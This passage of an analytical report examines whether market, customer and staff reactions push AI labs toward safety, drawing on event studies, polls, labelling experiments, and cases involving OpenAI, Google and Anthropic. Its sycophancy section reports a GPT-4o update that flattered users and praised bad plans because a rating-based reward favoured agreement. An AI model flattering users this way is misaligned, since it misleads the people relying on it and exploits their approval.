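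The result also weakens when the messier cases are added back. With 80 cases, the average fall for companies that harmed customers or investors shrinks to 1.32 percent. That fall is no longer statistically significant on one of the paper's two tests, but it is still significant on the other, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

The third-party result needs more caution than it usually gets. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is a little over two percentage points either way, so these companies could have suffered a typical loss of 1 or even 2 percent without the study detecting it. Seven of the offences were failures to report transactions properly, and four were weak controls against money laundering. Investors may therefore have reacted little because nobody had obviously been hurt, rather than because the victims were third parties.

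### Pollution

Pollution is a better test of third-party harm because it can make people ill who have never bought anything from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the market losses of companies that broke US environmental rules with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties, leaving little or no reputational loss. Companies with larger penalties also lost more market value, so investors seem to have been pricing in the legal costs. In the British cases, by contrast, the size of the payment did not predict the reputational loss.

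Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and got the same result. They then applied the method to more recent violations and found smaller share-price falls, with reputational losses still too small, on average, to distinguish from zero. The average legal penalty had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying it, and reputational losses did not make up for that relative decline.

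A few infamous disasters may have damaged companies' reputations without much affecting the average. But reputation was not a reliable restraint on ordinary polluters in either period. Pollution is the closest well-studied parallel to harm that an AI company's product does to people who don't use it.

### Do companies behave better afterwards?

A fall in the share price punishes shareholders, but it doesn't prove that managers become more careful. Other researchers have measured behaviour directly.

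In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers with serious violations. It generally did so when the fine exceeded $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except for the press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cutoff to isolate the effect of the publicity.

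Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the named employer had 73 percent fewer violations after a press release, according to a summary by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

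Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who are trading partners and can quit or demand more pay. Customers could react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

The shaming in this study depended on regulation, although people sometimes cite the study as proof that shaming works better. An inspector with a legal right of entry found the violations, and OSHA had imposed a large fine before it wrote the press release. Without inspections, OSHA would have had nothing to publicise, and employers could have disputed whatever a newspaper printed. The press release also told nearby employers that OSHA was active in their area, so some of them may have feared an inspection more than bad publicity. The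 study therefore shows only what reputation adds when legal inspections establish the facts.

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined fines at 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996, using the monthly pollution figures that each mill had to report. Regulators carried out 2,132 inspections in that time but issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for breaking the pollution limits.

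Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine against a mill cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills improved almost as much as the one fined. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because once it fines one mill, the others believe it might fine them. Formal warnings and orders that carried no financial penalty had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

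Shimshack and Ward's study draws on only 24 fines, and mills could have misreported their pollution. To check for this, they tested whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees also had a reason not to misreport, because they could be imprisoned for it, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution.

A $1 million fine is trivial to a frontier lab if managers compare it only with the lab's revenue, but a $48,000 fine can't have worried many paper companies either. A small fine can still change behaviour if companies take it as a sign that the regulator is watching and will act again. This works best when compliance costs companies little and the regulator can measure it every month, as it could with the mills. But delaying the release of a major AI model is expensive, and no regulator receives a monthly count of how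 often models behave dangerously.

Some evidence comes from AI itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, who found that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. Outsiders could measure these gaps without a subpoena, and could measure them again later to see whether the companies had fixed them.

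### Share prices after AI incidents

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) is an event study of AI incidents at five US financial companies. The average abnormal return was −21 percent. That drop is nearly as large as the first-day reaction to false accounts, and eight times the fall after British companies harmed their customers or investors.

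Five companies are too few to support an estimated average loss of 21 percent. If one fell by 80 percent and the other four by about 6 percent each, the average would still be 21 percent, though no company's loss would be close to that. If the five results instead had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible when the average is so large, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a loss of 46 percent to a gain of 4 percent.

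Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them. They attribute this to the incidents, but struggling companies may also be more likely to have incidents, or to lose investors over them. Shares in the rest of the financial industry fell 0.13 percent over three days, less than they move on many ordinary days. The study is decent evidence that an AI incident can coincide with a very large loss, but it provides almost no evidence of how large the losses typically are.

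A much larger study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), covers companies that use AI, whether or not they had suffered an incident. Ceccarelli and Wang measured share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted listed US companies, excluding technology companies, by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters.

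Over about two weeks, the worst-scoring fifth of companies lost 2.9 percent relative to the market, while the best-scoring fifth gained about 1 percent. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts, but insurance against a crash in the low-scoring companies' shares became more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to worry about rare, expensive AI accidents at badly run companies. They found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

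If Ceccarelli and Wang are right, investors reward careful management of AI before anything goes wrong, which is more than most of the theory requires. But all the companies in the main test share a single event date, so any other news in those two weeks that favoured high-scoring companies would look like the same effect. The pattern also reversed later. In 2023 and 2024, buying the low-scoring companies with high AI exposure and betting against the high-scoring ones would have earned about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang treat this return as investors' compensation for the extra risk. Investors may instead have overreacted in 2022 and then corrected themselves, in which case careless companies suffered only briefly.

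Recent event studies involving frontier labs mostly measure how new capabilities affect other companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as its events. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers news about AI agents in early 2026 and reports the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. Neither study measures what happens to a lab after a safety failure.

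It is hard to choose a benchmark for measuring reputational losses. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note from an economics consultancy, gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD is then no longer a good measure of how Intel's shares would have moved without the news.

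The AI industry has few large developers, so this distortion could be big. Suppose a lab's shares fall 5 percent after an accident. If its competitors' shares rise 2 percent because investors expect them to win the lab's customers, a comparison with those competitors shows a loss of 7 percent. If the competitors' shares instead fall 3 percent because investors expect stricter regulation of everyone, the same comparison shows a loss of only 2 percent.

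Share prices also react only to surprises. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Jiang and others, who found that prices fall less after an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. A small fall may therefore mean that investors don't care, or that the share price already reflected the risk.

### What carries over to frontier labs

Event studies need daily share prices, so they reveal little about the most important AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very large without publicly traded shares. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016 and found that three-quarters involved no company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI accounted for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, which owns Google. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues blame part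 of this gap in SEC coverage on a 2012 law in which Congress made it easier for large private companies to avoid public reporting, and they want those changes reversed.

Labs inside very large companies are nearly as hard to study. If an incident caused a $2 billion reputational loss at a lab whose parent company is worth $2 trillion, the parent's shares would fall by 0.1 percent, far too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

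If an AI lab were publicly listed, researchers could use its share price to estimate reputational losses, but they could detect only large losses from a single incident. For a lab worth $500 billion whose shares typically move 3 percent a day for unrelated reasons, the shares would have to fall about 10 percent over three days, or $50 billion, before researchers could be confident that the incident had an effect. They would therefore need either a catastrophe that caused a fall that large or many incidents from which to estimate a smaller average loss.

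Company filings are less direct evidence of which harms matter to investors. US companies must warn shareholders about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues examined the 1,901 incidents for which they could find company filings from both before and after. They used AI models, checked against human coders, to determine whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

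Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Disclosure of system failures rose from 39 percent of incidents in 2016–19 to 81 percent in 2024–26, while harms to society have remained almost entirely undisclosed.

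This resembles the pattern in studies of banks and polluters, but a filing records what a company and its lawyers think investors should know and doesn't measure losses. Company size may matter as well as who the victims are. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even the risks of system failures that affected them directly, possibly because one incident is too small to matter to a company that large. Allmendinger and colleagues leave it to future research to link incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices.

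The distinction between harm to customers and harm to strangers probably applies to frontier labs too, but it is less clear for AI than for pollution. When a paper mill poisons a river, its customers learn nothing about the quality of its paper. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, every business that has given the same agent access to its own systems has reason to be alarmed, so the lab could lose customers over harm to a third party. If a model helps someone make a weapon, however, a law firm that uses it to summarise contracts has no reason to expect worse summaries. Reputation should give labs the least incentive to prevent this kind of misuse, unless their staff and customers object on principle, which would have to be studied through surveys rather than share prices.

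The multiples of 7.5 and nine should not be applied to frontier labs. They reflect particular kinds of financial misconduct and the fines imposed at the time, and no one has estimated equivalent multiples for these labs.

The studies of behaviour may be the more useful guide. Labs compete for a small pool of skilled staff, as the employers in Johnson's study did for local workers, so official findings about one lab could plausibly make the others more careful. But this requires a regulator to find the facts and publish them. California keeps its AI incident reports out of the public record, so staff and customers may never read anything like the press releases that worked for OSHA.

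## Surveys and experiments on whether customers and workers reward safety

Customers and staff can press a lab to protect strangers only if they care about safety, can tell safer companies from less safe ones, and change what they buy or where they work. Polls from 2026 show that many people are worried. There is much less evidence that they can judge how safe a company is, or that they act on it.

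### How worried people are

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

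Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted the same month, found that 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." The wording makes it easy to express concern, since "could potentially" covers even a remote chance. The answers about companies are more relevant here. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

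One poll can mislead, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five that used random samples and different questions. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Three of them show how much the wording matters:

| Survey | US adults | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
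| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm than good | 34% expected more good than harm |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% called it "extremely good" |

In Pew's survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer, between mainly concerned and mainly excited about AI. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, about two people were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one.

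Americans are unusually negative about AI, though. Gallup surveyed adults in 37 countries, and in 34 of them more people felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The labs sell to all these countries, so American polls probably overstate how worried their average customer is.

None of these questions concerned a particular company, or asked what people would give up for a safer product.

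### Whether people can judge a safety claim

No published experiment seems to have tested whether customers can tell a frontier lab's substantive safety claim from an empty one when they see the two side by side. The nearest experiments use imaginary products or measure how labels affect trust.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles. Privacy attracted people most, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm came fifth overall, though it counted for about twice as much in medicine.

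These preferences were weak. In the model that Carroll and colleagues fitted, the chance that someone chooses system A over system B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's total appeal minus B's. Avoiding harm adds 0.144 more appeal than solidarity, the least popular principle. If two systems differ only in that A promises to avoid harm and B promises solidarity, 54 percent of people choose A. An average can hide a minority who care a lot, so Carroll and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups. The largest, with 47 percent of them, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and think regulation may serve it better than consumer choice.

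Participants saw only the designers' stated intentions, such as a system "designed to be fair in operation", and no evidence that the designers had succeeded. The experiment therefore measures only how much people like such promises.

Labels from an outside body might help if people could tell which labels to believe. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green trustworthiness label. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random. Participants read about the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI but not how a product got its colour, yet greener labels still raised trust, the intention to use the product and the price people would pay.

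Participants had reason to believe the labels, since the experimenter had told them what the colours meant. But those who knew more about AI followed the colours more closely, so expertise did not make them more suspicious of a rating with no stated basis. Participants also rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. If real customers do the same, a company that would get a red label is better off staying out of a voluntary scheme. The labels did not change what participants thought of the brands. This may mean that a bad rating doesn't harm a company's reputation, or only that participants couldn't remember sixteen invented brand names.

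Other experiments disagree about whether labels work at all:

- Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that labels could communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about privacy.
- Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference unless people trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, which were also the seals they understood least.
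- Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the AI seem more benevolent and easier to use, but didn't significantly change how people judged specific situations.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a possible reason for the mixed results. A label may raise trust in a system that people doubt, but not in one they already trust.

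A warning about a real fault may be more informative than a seal. *Sycophantic* chatbots flatter their users and take their side. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a test in which 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe warnings. A basic notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery or its effects reduced people's willingness to return to the chatbot by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. With a reduction of 0.15, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would still be keener to return than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 46 percent of the time. The warned users felt just as understood as the others, and the warnings did little to weaken the chatbot's influence on them.

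*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to rank providers by trust. Zou works at the company Profound. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 percent put Claude above Gemini. Of the people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users.

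Zou concludes that Claude has to earn trust through use. People who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it, and Zou's data can't separate the two explanations. If Zou is right, customers judge an assistant mostly by how it treats them rather than by the risk it poses to strangers.

### What people do with their money and their careers

Use of AI grew quickly while opinion of it worsened. In October 2025, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all by September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

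The people who worry about AI and the people who use it may be largely different, so widespread use doesn't show that people are insincere when they tell pollsters they are worried. In Pew's 2026 research, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*. With those figures, as few as 12 percent of adults could be in both groups. The real overlap is probably larger, but Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes a Gallup scientist who sees "a very strong relationship" between frequent use and lower worry. It isn't known whether using AI calms people or calm people use it more, but in either case many of the most worried people have no subscription they could cancel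 in protest.

Growth in the whole market also doesn't show whether customers move from less careful labs to more careful ones. The customer response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be an example. In ordinary times, the assistant people trust most is often not the one they use most. In Zou's survey, Claude won every head-to-head comparison on trust but was the main assistant of only 7 percent of users, against 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini.

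Habit explains some of this, because an assistant that remembers a user's conversations is harder to leave. But four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Claude's share of coding was 33 percent, nearly five times its overall share. That fits the theory that customers respond to quality they can quickly observe.

The gap between what users say and what they do is best measured for privacy. More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant was trained on those conversations.

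Zou calls this an information problem because people who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than people who didn't, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. But a two-point rise in concern goes with as many extra tools as knowing the policy does, so concern matters more than Zou's summary suggests. People may also come across the policy while looking for privacy settings.

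Zou then had users choose between imaginary plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. No real money was involved, and price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices. No plan offered less risk to other people, so the experiment can't show what customers would pay for that. Customers may even be willing to pay to avoid a measure that protects strangers, since human review is one way for a company to catch people who misuse its model.

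The sampling is also a reason for some caution. Zou recruited through Prolific, an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to resemble the population of AI users. Roser excludes such panels because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent in a random sample by Pew.

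Business customers might be better judges of safety, since they can employ experts and negotiate contracts, but there is very little public evidence on whether they pay more for safer models. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72 percent of users' paid plans for Microsoft Copilot, 33 percent for Claude and 21 percent for ChatGPT. Employees usually can't cancel these plans themselves, but a purchasing manager who is worried about safety can cancel thousands at once. Purchasing managers presumably worry more about being sued and about leaks of their own data than about harm to outsiders.

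Evidence on researchers is no better. There seem to be no good data on how safety affects their choice of employer, though even a small preference for careful employers could matter. Staff campaigns show that some employees will speak up, but they don't show how many people turn down jobs. In the closest experiment, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Among the public, 34 percent opposed the project when they read nothing about safeguards. Opposition rose to 60 percent when they read that there were none, but fell only to 30 percent when they read that there were some. AI researchers were slightly more supportive of the project on average.

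The question was about an unusual risk, and nobody had to give up a salary. Still, the lopsided result could plausibly apply to safety in general. If people already assume that a company has safeguards, it gains little by announcing them but loses a lot when someone reveals that they are missing. That gives the company more reason to avoid exposure than to exceed expectations.

### Why a worried public may not worry any one company

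Cancelling a subscription is a poor way for one person to make AI safer. Suppose a user would lose convenience worth $20 a month by leaving a favourite assistant. The user bears that whole loss, while the lab loses one customer among hundreds of millions and changes nothing. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice, so a person can sincerely say so and keep the subscription.

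Customers also have to agree on which company to leave. Suppose two labs have 100 customers each. At each lab, 64 customers think AI is developing too fast, 16 of those have an opinion about which lab is safer, and six of the 16 would put up with the trouble of switching. If four of the six at the first lab prefer the second, and three of the six at the second prefer the first, the first lab has a net loss of one customer, or one percent, even though nearly two-thirds of its customers are worried. General distrust makes this worse, because someone who thinks all the labs are reckless has no reason to prefer a competitor.

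A law avoids both problems because it binds every lab at once and people can support it without giving up a useful product. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, judged hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They generally preferred safety to innovation, and public rules to self-regulation by companies. People who want the government to handle safety may see no reason to consider it when choosing products. Their concern could then influence labs mainly through legislators. For example, a lab might improve its testing to head off a popular bill, which would be a response to public opinion even if no customers had left.

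Even a small share of customers can put pressure on a lab, however. Losing 5 percent of paying subscribers in a week would alarm most companies. Unlike general worry, a scandal can cause such a sudden loss, because everyone learns at the same moment which company to leave.

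## Cases of public backlash and press coverage

OpenAI has changed course within days of public criticism several times, but it has also ignored loud criticism from some of the same users. The episodes below show what kind of change backlash produces and what other pressures the company faced. They are well-known cases, so they can't show how often backlash works.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They could not reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that he later estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

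Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless it had been mutual, and that it would remove the promise from its standard paperwork.

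Press coverage led to an apology from Altman within one day and a binding change by OpenAI within six. Altman also said that staff had been rewriting the exit paperwork for about a month, so the coverage may only have sped up a change that was already coming. But freeing everyone who had already signed was a bigger step than rewriting the forms for future leavers, and OpenAI announced it only after the second article.

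Few ChatGPT users had a stake in these contracts, but every current employee did, because they would all leave one day. The law may also have helped. A US securities rule already barred companies from using agreements to stop people reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so in May 2024 a company lawyer could have foreseen a complaint. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

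The change could matter for safety even though it did not alter any model or test, because former employees are among the few outsiders who know how a lab makes its decisions. It is also hard to undo, since OpenAI can't withdraw what former employees have already said.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon began posting screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and bad decisions. By Sunday 27 April Altman had admitted on X that the model had become annoying and too eager to please. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

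In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. A model gets a numerical reward for good answers during training, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the effect of the existing reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

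The company then promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try updates early.

This episode changed how a lab tests its models more deeply than any other covered here, without any known legal action over the update. Some of the change lasted. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its safety report included a measure of flattery on which the new model did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o. Outsiders can't check whether the company has blocked a release because testers had a bad feeling about it.

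Users who tried the flattering version had preferred it, so a company that watched only ratings and usage would have kept it. The screenshots provoked a backlash because they showed people flattery aimed at somebody else.

### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu the same day. Many users were upset. Some had built their work around the old model, and others described losing a friend. The next day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it was on the menu for all of them. He promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

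Here the public pressed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a model that critics considered less safe. It had been at the centre of the flattery episode, and critics linked its warmth to emotional dependence. Altman wrote that August that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that he didn't want ChatGPT to reinforce the delusions of fragile users. OpenAI restored the model anyway. The decision shows that a company can be very responsive to its customers without becoming any safer.

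On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, on 13 February. Users again protested, organised petitions and flooded Altman's public appearances with comments, but this time OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

The complaints were much the same as in August, but OpenAI's position had changed. According to its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT*, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That could be several hundred thousand people, enough for a loud campaign but too few to hurt a company of OpenAI's size by leaving. OpenAI had also spent the six months making its newer models warmer, so the protesters were losing less. Several families were by then suing the company over harm they blamed on GPT-4o, which made the model more expensive to keep, though OpenAI did not give the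 lawsuits as its reason for retiring it.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. TechCrunch reported on 3 April that Google considered the release experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. On 9 April Fortune reported that the delay seemed to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and expanded it later that month.

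The model became generally available only in June, so Google published its model card about two months earlier than it had said it would, most likely because of the press coverage. But specialists complained that the first version contained little about dangerous capabilities, and the card came too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first three weeks.

In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, as TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to commit to a timetable for safety reports and to name the outside bodies that tested its models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and announced no new timetable.

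When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the model card at launch. Pressure from the lawmakers may have contributed, but there are at least two other possible reasons. That summer, Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to report on a model's risks to the AI Office. In September, California had passed an AI safety law requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model from January 2026, which gave Google good reason to start doing so early.

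### What Anthropic refused, and what the government did

In the disputes with OpenAI and Google, the law either played little part or supported what the critics wanted. In early 2026, by contrast, the US government tried to make Anthropic remove restrictions that many of the company's customers admired.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

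According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then agreed to remove most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

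On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat implied that the government could not do without a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

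Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then made the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access within hours.

The ban on contractors was the most dangerous of the measures for Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times what the military contract was worth.

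Anthropic kept both limits. It had given up most of the others in private, when the department was just a large customer asking for better terms, but it conceded nothing more once the demand became a public threat. This is only one case, but a company will find it embarrassing to drop a limit it has publicly called a matter of principle.

### How customers responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use:

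| US measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Saturday 28 February, compared with Friday | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users on Saturday, compared with Friday | −13% | +5% |
| Deletions of the app on Saturday, compared with Friday | +295% | Not given |
| One-star reviews on Saturday, compared with Friday | +775% | Not given |
| Rank in Apple's US app store by Saturday | Second | First |

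On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by at least 25% on each of two consecutive days, so some of the new users were paying.

The most quoted figure, the 295 percent rise in deletions, means that about four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. The share of users who left can't be calculated without knowing how many people normally delete the app. Over the first four days, deletions ran at about three times their usual level. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.4 percent of its users over those four days. Lee's other figures also suggest a modest loss. ChatGPT's US daily users were only 2 percent below the previous week, and part of the drop on Saturday was probably due to the weekend.

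ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience by drawing users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 percent of its own. A shift in customers that greatly changes the smaller company's business can therefore have little effect on the larger one's.

Not all of Claude's growth came from the dispute. It rose from 124th in the US app store on 28 January to sixth on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal, according to Market Realist. The dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, but Anthropic had also released new features, including one that let users import their saved history from another assistant. Similarweb, which measures app use, warned that the surge might partly reflect wider interest in AI (Invezz, *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, 2026).

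Even so, this is the best evidence so far that customers will reward a lab for protecting people other than themselves. Few Claude subscribers are likely to have expected the military to use Claude against them. Customers also had an unusually simple choice, because the two products were similar, one lab had refused and the other had accepted, and they could switch to a free alternative in a minute. However, their attention was narrow, since Anthropic's revision of its safety framework the same month did not stop the surge.

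The reward was probably small compared with the threat. Anthropic would need more than eight million extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to replace $2 billion in lost revenue.

### What OpenAI agreed to and then amended

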